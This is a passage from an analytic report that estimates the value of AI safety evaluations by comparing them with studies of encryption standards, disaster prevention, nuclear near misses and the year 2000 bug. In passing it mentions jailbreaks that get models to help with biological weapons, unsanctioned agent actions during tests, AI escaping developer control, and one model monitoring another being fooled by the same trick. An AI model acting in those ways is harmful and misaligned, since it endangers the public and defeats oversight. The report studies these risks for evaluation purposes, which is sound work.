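| Education | 12 | 0.37% | 88 | 23.4 |
| Health care and social assistance | 13 | 0.45% | 555 | 124.4 |
| Public administration | 16 | 1.9% | 376 | 20.1 |

Half of the $250.6 billion comes from 13 respondents in health care, whose organizations employ 0.45 percent of the people in that sector. The calculation multiplies their benefits by 224, so a respondent who overstated the benefit by $10 million would add $2.2 billion to the national total. The 0.45 percent is also partly a guess, because some respondents didn't report how many people they employed and Leech and colleagues filled in an average.

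The number of jobs is also a poor measure of how much an organization gains from encryption. The 13 respondents' benefits come to about $6,200 per employee, compared with about $500 in manufacturing. The extrapolation applies this figure to 20.2 million people, including hospital cleaners and child-care workers. The survey went out largely through associations of computer-security and health-technology managers, whose organizations probably depend more on encryption than a small nursing home does.

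A more cautious calculation would extrapolate only in manufacturing and information, the two sectors where respondents' organizations account for more than a tenth of the jobs. In the other five, it would count only the respondents' own benefits. The total would then be $13.9 billion and the ratio about 110, which is still very high but an eighteenth of the published figure.

Leech and colleagues write in an appendix that the true benefits could be much lower or much higher than their estimates, and that they could not sensibly quantify the uncertainty. NIST nevertheless called $250 billion the "minimum" benefit in the headline of a press release.

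### Full credit for joint work

Many programs succeed only because several parties contribute. ATP and the National Science Foundation gave similar sums to the same photonics project, and company officials believed that neither agency would have funded it without the other. NIST says its economists therefore credited ATP with half of the expected benefits. This split prevents both agencies from claiming the full amount, but it doesn't measure ATP's counterfactual value. If the officials were right, all of the benefits would have been lost without ATP.

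It makes more sense to treat the two grants as one decision and compare all the benefits with all the costs. Economists who studied ATP's software projects did something similar, comparing all the benefits of the resulting products with everything anyone had spent to develop them. This shows whether the whole effort was worthwhile, but not whether the benefits depended on ATP's money.

The AES figures have the opposite fault, since they include everybody's benefits but only NIST's costs. Many cryptographers outside NIST helped test the candidates, and the National Security Agency alone contributed an estimated 13 person-years. Including those years at an assumed $250,000 each would lower the benefit-cost ratio for the 74 organizations from 29 to about 26. Users' own costs could matter more. Over three quarters of the private users who answered said that changing to AES required significant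 hardware or software upgrades, although some would have faced similar costs with another new cipher. By contrast, O'Connor and Loomis subtracted $5 billion in adoption costs from the $11 billion that role-based access control had saved its users.

### Assuming that nobody else would have acted

Economists can misjudge what would have happened without a program even if every user answers accurately. The TREC study assumed that nobody else would have started such a program for 18 years. Leech and colleagues were more careful in their study of AES. They expected that without NIST, several ciphers would have competed until about 2005, and then something like Camellia, a Japanese cipher published in 2000, would have come into wide use. Yet the yearly benefits they report peak in 2017, and 88 percent of the benefits' present value comes from the years after 2005.

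They did this because they thought users would have kept paying to run several ciphers side by side, and because only 19 percent of the answers to their survey predicted that industry would settle on one strong alternative. But the average private user did not begin adopting AES until 2010, five years after Camellia received international approval. If a substitute as good as AES had been in general use from 2006, and someone else had maintained it at the same cost, the ratio for the 74 organizations would fall from 29 to about 3.8.

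That correction is probably too large. Some American experts thought that Camellia would not have existed without NIST's competition. If they were right, Camellia isn't evidence of what would have happened without NIST. But the size of the change shows that the estimate depends heavily on a date nobody observed.

O'Connor and Loomis assumed that without NIST, role-based access control would have arrived one year later and cost software companies slightly more to develop. On that assumption, NIST was responsible for $1.1 billion of the $6.0 billion in net benefits. This is much more believable than assuming the technology would never have been invented. The one-year figure came from Gallaher, O'Connor and Kropp (2002), *The Economic Impact of Role-Based Access Control*, which credited NIST with 44 percent of the benefits it forecast. In O'Connor and Loomis's later study, the same delay gives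 NIST only about 18 percent.

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on when the study period ends. A one-year delay moves each year's benefit into the following year, so within a fixed period the only loss is the final year's benefit. Before discounting, nearly all of the $1.1 billion is the net benefit for 2009. If the study period had ended in 2004, the same delay would have cost about $270 million.

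### What the studies leave out

The studies probably also miss a great deal of value. They mostly count benefits only to industries in direct contact with NIST, so the ratio of 4 for its cholesterol standards leaves out benefits to patients.

A study of a related program shows how large the benefits to patients can be. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives laboratories and test manufacturers a common reference for measuring cholesterol accurately. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Lipid Standardization in the United States*, Hoerger, Wittenborn and Young (2011) began with published estimates that lower cholesterol and statin drugs had saved 1.35 million years of life in 2000, relative to 1980. They then asked four experts how much of the fall in cholesterol was due to standardized testing. The median answer was 5 percent, which would make the benefit $7.6 billion a year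 if a year of life is valued at $113,000. With a share of 0.5 percent and $50,000 per year of life, the benefit would be $338 million a year, compared with the program's annual cost of $1.7 million.

Including the patients corrects an omission, but it requires a very uncertain guess about how much of the improvement the program caused. The four experts' answers ran from 2 or 3 percent to more than 50 percent. The comparison also sets the results of two decades of work against one year's cost. But the benefits are so large that even a much smaller share would cover the cost. Hoerger and colleagues also supposed that the program had caused 1 percent of the improvement and that closing it would undo only a tenth of that, because laboratories would not return to the accuracy of 1980. At $50,000 per year of life, closing the program would then cost about $68 million a year, or 40 times the savings.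 For a decision about next year's budget, this is a better estimate than the total of past benefits.

The studies also commonly leave out improvements in quality. Link and Scott note that most of the NIST studies concentrate on avoided costs, because it is harder to say what caused an improvement in quality or a faster research project. In the AES study, Leech and colleagues valued the errors that NIST's product tests uncovered at what manufacturers spent to correct them, reasoning that the testing must be worth at least that much to the manufacturers. It may be worth far more to a customer whose data would otherwise have leaked. But manufacturers need NIST's certificate to sell encryption products to the federal government, so they may also correct errors that would never have hurt anyone.

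Some studies also leave out benefits that come after the study date. AES was still in use after 2017, the year with the highest reported benefits. Another five years at the 2017 level of benefits and costs would raise the benefit-cost ratio for the 74 organizations from 29 to about 38.

Negative results are harder to include because they leave few users to interview. The AES competition revealed serious flaws in some of the 15 candidates, which spared companies that might have built products on them from discovering the flaws later. Experts cited WEP, an early Wi-Fi encryption method that industry standardized in 1997 without enough scrutiny, as a warning of what can happen otherwise. The AES survey has no benefit category for the losses avoided when nobody adopts a bad cipher.

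Finally, some people benefit without ever hearing of the program. The AES study values an avoided data breach at the average cost to the company that suffers it. That figure leaves out the customers whose medical or bank records would have been stolen, and a survey of security managers could not have reached them.

### Are the estimates conservative?

Economists who write these studies often point to such omissions and call their results conservative. Link and Scott say the ratios systematically underestimate the true benefits, and Leech and colleagues describe even the $250 billion as a lower bound. Leech's team did make several cautious choices. For example, many respondents thought the cost of running several ciphers rises exponentially with their number, but the calculation assumes it rises linearly and includes only one extra cipher.

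Omissions don't cancel a wrong counterfactual, however, because the omitted benefits might also have happened without the program. Let G be the benefits that a study measures and O the benefits it omits, and let s be the share of both that would not have happened otherwise. The true benefit, apart from any savings in other people's costs, is

s × (G + O)

and a study that reports G is conservative only if

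O / G > (1 − s) / s

The hypothetical evaluator found 20 flaws, and others would have found 15 of them, so s is one quarter. G would then be an underestimate only if the omitted benefits were more than three times as large as the measured ones. If others would have found 18 of the 20, the omitted benefits would have to be more than nine times as large.

By this standard, the AES ratio of 29 may well be conservative. Even if a substitute had taken over from 2006, the omitted benefits would need to be only about seven times the measured ones for the ratio to hold, and AES has far more users worldwide than the 74 organizations in that calculation. This defense doesn't work for the ratio of 1,976, because the extrapolation already includes most of the missing American users, leaving much less omitted benefit to offset a mistaken counterfactual.

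The studies also omit some downsides. AES put a large part of the world's data under a single cipher, so anyone who broke it could read all of that data. If several ciphers were in use, breaking one would expose only some of it. AES prevented that variety, which Leech and colleagues count only as a cost avoided.

### Which errors matter more for AI safety evaluation

Sampling should be less of a problem for AI safety evaluation than it was for AES. An economist could interview every company that builds the most advanced models, so would not have to multiply 13 answers by 224. Selection bias is also avoidable, because an evaluator tests few enough models for a study to cover every test, including those that found nothing. An evaluator that chose its own examples would probably choose the most alarming flaws it had found. Leaving out benefits after the study date matters less for tests of short-lived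 models, but it still matters for testing software and methods.

Mistakes about what others would have done matter more for AI safety evaluation than for encryption standards. AES has lasted for decades, so it matters little if an estimate of when a rival cipher would have appeared is off by six months. If an estimate of when someone else would have found a flaw in a new AI model is off by that much, the error could cover most of the time the model is in use. Credit is also hard to divide for nearly every finding, because evaluators depend on the company to fix the flaws they find.

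The AES study left out several groups, including people who never knew of the program, but such people are the main beneficiaries of a safety test. Negative results also matter more for safety tests, because a model that passes may reach the public sooner or with fewer restrictions. That is a benefit if the test was right, but a wrong result can cause false assurance, which is harm that happens because passing made people less careful than they would have been without the test.

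One of these errors raises the estimate and the other lowers it, and either can be larger. Suppose each of the 20 flaws the hypothetical evaluator found carried $2 million in expected harm, and the companies would have borne a tenth of it. If an economist asked the companies what the findings were worth to them, and they ignored what other testers would have found, they would answer $4 million. That is far too low if other testers would have missed five of the flaws, because the evaluator then prevented $10 million in expected harm. If those testers would have missed only one, the evaluator prevented $2 million, and the survey's figure is double the actual value.

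## How has value been assigned to disasters that did not happen?

Disaster planners have tried to value prevention for much longer than AI evaluators have. They can't observe the damage a prevented disaster would have caused, so they estimate it from other evidence. The amount of evidence depends mostly on how common the disaster is. Wildfires destroy enough American homes for economists to compare protected houses with unprotected ones. Reactor meltdowns are so rare that engineers study near misses instead. The worst failures people feared from the year 2000 computer bug never happened, and it is still unclear how much of the repair work was worth its cost.

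### Wildfires

After a fire in Oakland killed 25 people in 1991, California began requiring fire-resistant roofs on new homes in dangerous areas. In 2008 it extended the rules to walls, windows, vents and decks. *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021), a draft of the study they published in 2026, estimates how many homes these rules saved. It uses records of 55,408 single-family homes inside the boundaries of 112 fires in California and four other western states between 2003 and 2020. The fires destroyed 39 percent of the homes.

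Baylis and Boomhower compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire, because new houses may stand in safer or more dangerous places than old ones. A house built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of about 40 percent. In places without such rules, newer houses did only slightly better than old ones, and that difference could have been chance. Baylis and Boomhower subtracted it because newer houses might survive more often for reasons unrelated to the rules. The remaining effect was 13.1 percentage points in the areas where the state sets the rules directly.

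The rules also protected neighboring homes. An older house within 10 meters raised a home's risk by 2 to 3 percentage points, while a house that met the new rules did not. The effect disappeared at 30 to 40 meters, which is about as far as fire experts expect a burning house to threaten another.

Some owners would have chosen fire-resistant materials without a law, and the 13.1 points already allow for this displacement. From state inspections of destroyed and surviving homes, Baylis and Boomhower estimate that about a third of owners would have done so. For an owner who needed the law to choose them, the effect is 13.1 / (1 − 0.33), or about 19.5 points.

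Turning this into money requires the chance of a fire, which the comparison can't supply because every house in it was in one. Baylis and Boomhower took that chance from a US Forest Service model. They put the loss of a house at about $978,000, including its contents, temporary housing and cleanup, and the extra cost of building a fire-resistant one at $15,660. At a discount rate of 5 percent, 40 years of protection are worth about 18 times the first year's. If p is the yearly chance of a fire, the rules break even when

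p × 0.195 × $978,000 × 18 = $15,660

which makes p roughly 0.45 percent, or one fire in about 220 years. With four close neighbors to protect as well, 0.27 percent is enough. Replacing the roof and walls of an existing house costs $62,760, which is worthwhile only in the most dangerous places.

AI evaluators could copy half of this calculation by staging the same attacks on a model before and after a company fixes the flaws they found, and measuring how much less often the attacks succeed. But they have no equivalent of the Forest Service's fire probabilities. And unlike fires, attackers choose their targets. If one company's model becomes harder to misuse, some will switch to another, so the fall in successful attacks on the first model overstates the benefit to the public.

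### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricanes are a closer parallel to AI evaluation than wildfires are, because test results, like forecasts, have value only if someone acts on them, while a fire-resistant roof works whether or not anyone thinks about it. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied all 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States from 2005 to 2022. For each county, they compared the official wind forecasts for the last three days before landfall with the actual wind. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the forecasts, funded the research.

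They first checked whether forecasts change behavior. Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds got $36 million more in federal money for protective measures, such as evacuations and temporary levees, than counties with a milder forecast. They then checked whether forecast errors are costly. Among counties with equally strong winds, underestimating the wind speed by 8 to 10 meters per second added more than $220 million to a county's damage and more than $20 million to federal recovery spending.

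To value a better forecast, Molina and Rudik derived a formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of the forecast error, and let β be the amount by which damage and recovery costs rise when the squared error rises by one unit. The value of reducing σ by a small amount is then

2σβ × (reduction in σ)

In their data, σ averages 1.4 meters per second, and β is about $5.5 million for a county with hurricane-force winds. A typical year's progress reduced σ by 0.046, so it was worth 2 × 1.4 × $5.5 million × 0.046, or about $700,000 per county in each hurricane.

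The formula can be used without knowing what people spent on sandbags or evacuation, because it assumes they already choose the precautions that minimize their total expected costs. Another dollar of precautions would then prevent only a dollar of expected damage, so the costs and benefits of the small adjustments people make after a better forecast cancel out. This probably wouldn't hold for AI, because a company that bears only a tenth of the harm from its model will take too few precautions. Even a perfectly accurate test may not change that, but if it does, the benefit could be much larger than the formula implies.

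The world without the improvement comes from a trend. Wind forecasts were getting better by about 0.4 percent a year until 2007, when NOAA started a program to improve them, and by 3 percent a year afterward. Molina and Rudik calculated what the 26 later hurricanes would have cost if the old trend had continued. They found that the faster progress reduced total costs by 19 percent, or about $2 billion per hurricane. (An earlier version of their paper, which covered only major hurricanes, also found 19 percent, but that came to $5 billion each.)

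Across 26 hurricanes, the savings are about $52 billion, or about 200 times the program's 2009 to 2019 budget of about $250 million. The program may not have caused all of the savings, because satellites and computers were improving anyway and American forecasters also use a European weather model. Even if the program caused only a tenth of the extra progress, the resulting savings would be about 20 times its budget.

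The result also supports the earlier doubts about asking beneficiaries what a program is worth to them. According to Molina and Rudik, surveys suggest that households in hurricane areas value recent forecast improvements at about $300 million a year. Molina and Rudik's own estimate is about $3.5 billion a year. Insurers and the government pay for much of the damage, which may explain part of the gap.

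Forecasts that underestimated the danger greatly increased the damage, while overestimates slightly reduced it, presumably because people prepared more than they needed to. Molina and Rudik still warn against exaggerating forecasts, because unnecessary precautions cost money, which they did not measure, and people may stop trusting the warnings. For an AI evaluator, an underestimate is a test that misses a danger and so creates false assurance.

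This method needs many forecasts with known outcomes. Molina and Rudik had 95,263 observations, each for one county in one hurricane. An AI evaluator that rates how much a model would help criminals could collect similar data for common crimes such as fraud, if companies and the police shared what happened after the model's release. It could not collect such data for engineered epidemics.

### Savings that come from a model

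Many public claims about disaster prevention rest on modeled rather than observed losses. The best-known American figures come from *Mitigation Saves* (2020), by the National Institute of Building Sciences, a nonprofit that Congress created. It estimates that adopting modern building codes saves $11 for every dollar spent, and that federal grants for disaster protection save $6. Strengthening existing buildings, building beyond code requirements, and protecting utilities and transport each save $4.

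Engineers usually calculate such savings by estimating how often floods, storms or earthquakes of each size occur, and how much damage each would do with and without the protection. The expected benefit in a year is

Σ fₖ × (Lₖ − L′ₖ)

where fₖ is the yearly chance of an event of size k, Lₖ is the loss without protection and L′ₖ is the loss with it. Suppose that raising a house above flood level costs $50,000. It would prevent $30,000 in damage from a moderate flood, which comes one year in 10, and $100,000 from a severe flood, which comes one year in 100. The expected benefit is $3,000 + $1,000 = $4,000 a year. Over 50 years, discounted at 3 percent, that is worth about $103,000, for a benefit-cost ratio of about 2. At 7 percent, the ratio is only 1.1.

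The institute estimated national totals by extrapolating from a sample of projects. A fact sheet on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website, explains the calculation for federal grants to buy up buildings in areas where rivers flood. The sampled projects had an average ratio of savings to cost of about 7. The government had spent $11.5 billion on all its river-flood grants, so the institute concluded that they would eventually save $82 billion. The studies of encryption extrapolated in the same way, though the sample here is probably more representative than the 13 health-care respondents were.

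RMS's *The Mysterious Mitigation Multiple* (2018) questions such figures. RMS, which sells catastrophe models, asks whether someone picked out the successful investments afterward, and whether the figures discount future savings. It also doubts that a few decades of records are enough to measure the benefits, because extreme events are so rare, and suggests that only a catastrophe model can capture those benefits. RMS has a commercial interest in that answer, but it is probably right about the rarest events. For those events, the estimate is only as good as the model's assumptions about how often they happen.

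Selection is a problem for the figure on federal grants because the law requires the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund only cost-effective projects, which, as RAND explains, means a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1. The average for approved projects is therefore a poor guide to the return on a typical idea for flood protection. *It's Payback Time*, from the environmental policy nonprofit EESI, describes how people misused an earlier ratio. In 2005 the institute had found that FEMA's projects saved $4 for every dollar spent and made clear that this applied only to those projects, but others cited the figure in support of very different work.

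Some managers and reviewers of the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) also had a stake in its findings. They included staff of FEMA, which makes the grants, and of the International Code Council, which writes the building codes. The institute describes the study as "truly independent". An AI evaluator that commissioned a study of its own value would face the same suspicion of bias, as NIST does.

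A loss model is less useful for AI catastrophes than for floods. In the example of the raised house, three quarters of the benefit comes from moderate floods, which happen often enough for engineers to check the model. If the model were wrong about severe floods by a factor of two, the total benefit would change by at most a quarter. With AI catastrophes, all of the benefit comes from events with no record, so doubling their assumed frequency doubles the estimated benefit.

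### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear accidents are also too rare for regulators to rely on counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has therefore run the Accident Sequence Precursor program since 1979. Federal rules require plants to report equipment failures and other safety problems. The program's analysts use these reports to estimate how close each event came to damaging the reactor core, the part that holds the fuel.

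The score is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of core damage given what actually went wrong. Analysts start from a model of the plant that lists the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage, with a probability for each step. They set the failures that occurred to 1 and leave the others at their usual values. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the power grid, and one of its two emergency generators turns out to be broken. If the other generator fails 5 percent of the time, and operators then fail to restore power in time in 10 percent of cases, the score is

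1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 5 in 1,000. (These numbers are made up, and real models contain thousands of sequences.) The NRC calls an event a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC scored that at about 6 in 1,000.

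Analysts can also estimate the expected harm from a hidden fault even if no storm ever exposed it. Suppose one of a plant's generators was broken for 30 days, and the plant loses grid power about once in 33 years. The chance of losing power during those days is about 0.25 percent, and the fault raised the risk of core damage by about 12 in a million. If core damage would cost $100 billion, the expected harm was about $1.2 million, or $39,000 a day. An inspector who found the fault 20 days sooner than anyone else would have prevented about $780,000 in expected harm.

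An AI evaluator would like to calculate something very close to this for a flaw that it finds before the company does. Near misses also make years without an accident more informative, because a steady fall in their number and severity is some evidence that a safety program works, provided that plants keep reporting them.

To do the same for AI, evaluators would need an agreed sequence of failures and a known failure rate for each step. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon leads to an attack only if someone wants to use it, the model's instructions are correct, and the attacker gets the materials, produces the weapon and releases it before anyone intervenes. Testers might find that the instructions are correct half the time, but experts could reasonably put the chance of all the other steps happening anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The score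 would then lie between 5 in 1,000 and 5 in a million, a range that covers almost all of the NRC's scale, from significant precursors to minor ones.

Cyberattacks are more promising because their stages are well known and testers can run a model through each stage hundreds of times on a practice network. However, a practice network may not reproduce how a real company's defenders would react. People don't yet agree on what the stages would be for an AI system that escapes its developers' control. Evaluators could still record events such as unsanctioned actions by AI agents during tests, but they couldn't say how close any of these events came to a catastrophe.

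The steps of an AI failure may also depend on each other. In the generator example, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the first generator's failure does not make the second more likely to fail. If both contain the same faulty part, the risk is much higher than the product, and nuclear models include a correction for this. The problem could be worse in AI, where a company may use one copy of a model to monitor another, and a trick that works on one may well work on the other.

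Nuclear analysts have decades of records on equipment that changes slowly, such as pumps, valves and generators, while an AI model may be obsolete before anyone has enough data on its failures. But testers can run a new model thousands of times in a day, which nobody can do with a reactor. AI evaluators therefore lack data mainly on the steps that involve people, such as how many attackers there are and how often the police stop them.

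### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and programmers feared that on January 1, 2000, these programs would read the year as 1900. Banks, power companies and governments spent years finding and fixing the problem. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion. Few serious failures occurred, and both supporters and critics of the spending cited this as proof that they had been right.

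If the repairs mattered, countries that spent little on them should have had more trouble. Italy, South Korea and Russia did much less than the United States or Britain, and they also got through the date change without major failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed this out in 2005 and argued that much of the spending had been unnecessary. He thought many organizations could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it.

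The comparison is good evidence against the most expensive repairs, but much weaker evidence about the repair effort as a whole. Countries that spent little often relied less on computers. They also used software from the same large companies, which had corrected their products for customers everywhere. Suppose that without any repairs, each country would have had 1,000 serious failures. Updates from software companies prevent 900 of them in every country, and a thorough national program prevents 80 of the other 100. A country without such a program has 100 failures and a country with one has 20. The comparison shows a difference of 80, although the two kinds of repair together prevented 980 failures in the country with the program.

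Which number matters depends on the decision. A finance minister considering a national program needs the 80, because the software updates will arrive anyway, while someone asking whether the world should have ignored the bug needs the 980. AISI's work is more like the software updates than a national repair program, so a comparison between countries would miss most of its effect.

Unlike with most disasters, programmers could also test the effects of the year 2000 bug in advance by setting a computer's clock forward. Anyone who had kept unrepaired copies of a sample of programs could have run them in January 2000, counted the failures and estimated what the repairs had prevented. Similarly, when an evaluator finds a flaw in a safeguard, AI companies could keep the old version, replay later attacks against it in a closed test, and see how many would have succeeded without the fix.

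Quiggin's suggestion of waiting for something to break works only if failures are small and easy to reverse. Many year 2000 errors were, such as a wrong date on an invoice, but one in Sheffield, England, caused a hospital computer to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give about 150 of them the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome. For AI, waiting may be sensible for flaws that produce offensive text, but not for flaws that could help to start an epidemic.

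### Checking old forecasts

Governments rely on forecasts when they can't observe a program's benefits, and environmental rules can show how accurate such forecasts are. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reviewed nine case studies, covering 24 rules and 34 outcomes, that compared official forecasts with later measurements. A forecast counts as accurate if it was within about 25 percent of the later estimate.

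| | Too high | Too low | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Benefits or effectiveness | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Morgenstern sees a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. He adds that the cases are too few and too varied for statistical conclusions, and the 34 outcomes are not independent. Nine of the ten overestimates of cost come from two programs, one on the energy efficiency of household appliances and the other on loans to sewage plants in four states. These programs also account for nine of the twelve benefit forecasts that were accurate or too low. Without them, 10 of the 13 remaining benefit forecasts were too high. Several of those 13 also come from rules on the same industry, paper mills, so 10 in 13 isn't a reliable error rate for government forecasts, but it is a reason to be skeptical when an agency predicts large benefits from its own work.

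One cause of the errors was misjudging the counterfactual, which can also inflate estimates of an evaluator's value. According to Morgenstern, agencies often relied on old information about what firms were already doing. In at least one case, the Environmental Protection Agency overlooked pollution cuts that companies had already made in response to state rules or voluntary programs, so it overestimated both the cost and the benefit of its own rule. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake if it judged a company's safeguards by last year's model.

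Forecasts can also go wrong when technology changes. In 2013 and 2014, the price of credits under a renewable fuel rule, which gives an upper limit for the rule's cost, exceeded the official forecast by as much as 1,400 percent. The forecast had not allowed for delays in developing new biofuels. AI changes faster than biofuels did, so forecasts of what an evaluation program will achieve in five years deserve even less trust.

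In some of the case studies, researchers found clever ways to construct the missing comparison. The Food and Drug Administration required egg farmers to control a type of salmonella that people catch mainly from eggs. In a study that Morgenstern describes, Lutter compared illness from that type with illness from other types of salmonella, which are common in poultry but not in eggs. He could not detect any effect of the rule.

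The same design might work for AI. If evaluators test a model's safeguards against fraud but not against a similar crime, researchers could compare how the two kinds of misuse change after the company acts on the results. Both would involve the same model and the same users, so researchers would not need to find a company or country without an evaluator. The comparison would be imperfect, because a fix for one kind of misuse may also block the other, and criminals may switch from one to the other.

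### The data each method needs

| Method | Data it needs | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing protected and unprotected cases | Many incidents, some without the protection | Possible for common misuse; staged attacks can replace some real ones |
| Valuing better warnings | Many forecasts with known outcomes | Test results, but few records of what happened after release |
| Modeling losses | How often events of each size occur, and the damage with and without protection | No observed frequency for catastrophes |
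| Scoring near misses | An agreed sequence of failures, a rate for each step and reliable reporting | Rates for some steps of a cyberattack; no agreed sequence for loss of control |
| Comparing countries | Countries with different protection but similar exposure | Very little, because the same models are on sale almost everywhere |
| Checking old forecasts | Written forecasts and later measurements | Little so far, but evaluators could start writing forecasts now |

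For common harms such as fraud and routine hacking, AI evaluators could have usable estimates within a few years if companies shared data on misuse. For catastrophes, evaluators can observe only the early steps, such as whether a safeguard holds and whether the model's help is correct. Experts have to judge the probabilities of the later steps, and a dollar value for preventing an AI catastrophe can't be more certain than those probabilities.

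## How does a test result turn into lower risk?

A test result, like a hurricane forecast, is useful only if it changes what someone does. Decision theorists call the expected gain from being able to make a better decision after seeing a result the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the reduction in expected loss if the decision-maker uses the result in the best possible way:

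value = L − Σ P(x) × L(x)

Here L is the expected loss from the best choice without the test, P(x) is the chance of result x, and L(x) is the expected loss from the best choice after seeing that result.

Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $50 million in harm. The company can delay the release and rework the safeguards, which costs $8 million and removes the flaw if there is one. Without a test, the company does better to release the model, because the expected harm is $5 million, less than the cost of the delay. With a perfect test, the company would delay only if the model had the flaw. This would cut the expected loss to $0.8 million, so the test is worth $4.2 million. A test that detects the flaw half the time when it is present, and never raises a false alarm, is worth $2.1 million.

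Both tests are worth nothing if the company will release on schedule whatever they show. A test can also be worthless to a company that is willing to change its mind, if neither result would change the best decision. If the flaw would cause $200 million in harm, the expected harm without testing is $20 million and delaying is the better choice. The weaker test finds half of all flaws, so a clean result would still leave a 5.3 percent chance of a flaw, or $10.5 million in expected harm, and the company should still delay.

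*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies an AI agent that conducts job interviews and models what its owner gains from testing it. The paper proves that testing has no gross value if repairs can't depend on the results, so the owner loses what the tests cost. Testing is also worthless if repairs are free and engineers would fix everything regardless. Between these extremes, testing helps engineers decide what to fix first. A long queue of unrepaired faults suggests that another engineer would do more good than another tester.

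Evaluators can check for this problem before they start. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks them to report the decisions a result will inform and the outcomes that would trigger an action, such as blocking a release. If an evaluator can't name any, the money is probably better spent on a different test.

### The chain from test to prevented catastrophe

A public test can prevent a catastrophe only if some things go wrong first and several others then go right. The values in this table are invented.

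| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a release is dangerous | 0.01 |
| m | Chance that the company misses the danger | 0.4 |
| f | Chance that the public evaluator then finds it | 0.5 |
| a | Chance that someone acts on the finding | 0.5 |
| r | Share of the danger that the action removes | 0.8 |
| c | Chance that a dangerous release ends in catastrophe | 0.01 |

The risk reduction per release is the product:

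p × m × f × a × r × c = 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.000008

This is 8 in a million, or one catastrophe prevented per 125,000 releases. If the company repairs every danger it finds, the risk without the evaluator is p × m × c, or 40 in a million. The evaluator therefore removes a fifth of that risk.

The result is counterfactual only if m is the chance that everyone else misses the danger. The 0.4 matches the earlier example, in which the companies would have missed eight of 20 flaws. A nonprofit would have found three of those eight, which lowers m to 0.25 and the result to 5 in a million.

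The risk reduction is a product, so doubling any one number doubles it. Perfect tests would raise f from 0.5 to 1 and the risk reduction to 16 in a million. Persuading companies to act on every finding would reduce risk by the same amount. The 0.5 for how often they act now is only a placeholder, and the real rate has to be estimated from evidence.

The chance of finding a danger depends partly on how much access the company gives testers. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often have to share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Suppose 20 days of testing give a 50 percent chance of finding a danger, with the same chance of success each day. Four days would then give only a 13 percent chance, and the risk reduction would fall from 8 to about 2 in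 a million.

### Shared blind spots

The value of f is easy to get wrong because it covers only the dangers that the company missed. Imagine 100 dangerous models. The company catches 60 of them, and the public evaluator, working separately, catches 50. If their misses are unrelated, the evaluator should catch about half of the 40 models that the company missed. But if they use similar methods, 46 of the evaluator's 50 might be models that the company also caught, leaving only four of the 40 that it missed. Then f would be 0.1 and the risk reduction 1.6 in a million. The evaluator catches 50 percent of the dangerous models in both cases, so its overall success rate is a poor measure of its counterfactual value.

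There is good evidence that separate teams make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same program independently. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused at least two of the 48 programs to fail together, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the instructions that were ambiguous or especially hard.

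When Ron and colleagues had the programs vote in groups of three, the average number of failures still fell, from 387 to 131. It would have been less than one if the programs had failed independently.

Public evaluators and companies may also share blind spots because both use AI models to score test results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth using

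effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 judges. More capable models may not solve this. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more closely correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Testers can also miss a harm because developers left it off the list that testers work from. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that even thorough testing from that list won't find the harm. Gaikwad found that a current model's responses to non-English prompts included harms that English tests missed, and argues for evaluators who work in different settings from the developers.

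A weaker evaluator can therefore lower risk more than a stronger one. Suppose a small team catches only 20 of the 100 dangerous models, but 12 of them are among the 40 that the company missed. Its f is 0.3, so it lowers risk by 4.8 in a million, three times as much as the evaluator that catches 50 but tends to miss the same ones as the company. Government bodies that work with weapons specialists can use that expertise to look for dangers the company might miss. They could measure how much their findings differ from the company's by planting known flaws in a copy of a model and having the company and their own evaluators search for them separately.

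### False assurance and false alarms

A test that fails to find a danger can do harm, which the calculation has so far ignored, because people may become less careful after a clean result than it justifies. In the example, a model that has passed the company's tests has a 0.40 percent chance of being dangerous. Ignoring false alarms, a clean result from the public evaluator lowers this to 0.20 percent, or only to 0.36 percent if the evaluator's tests share blind spots with the company's. In either case, someone who treats the clean result as proof of safety will be too careless.

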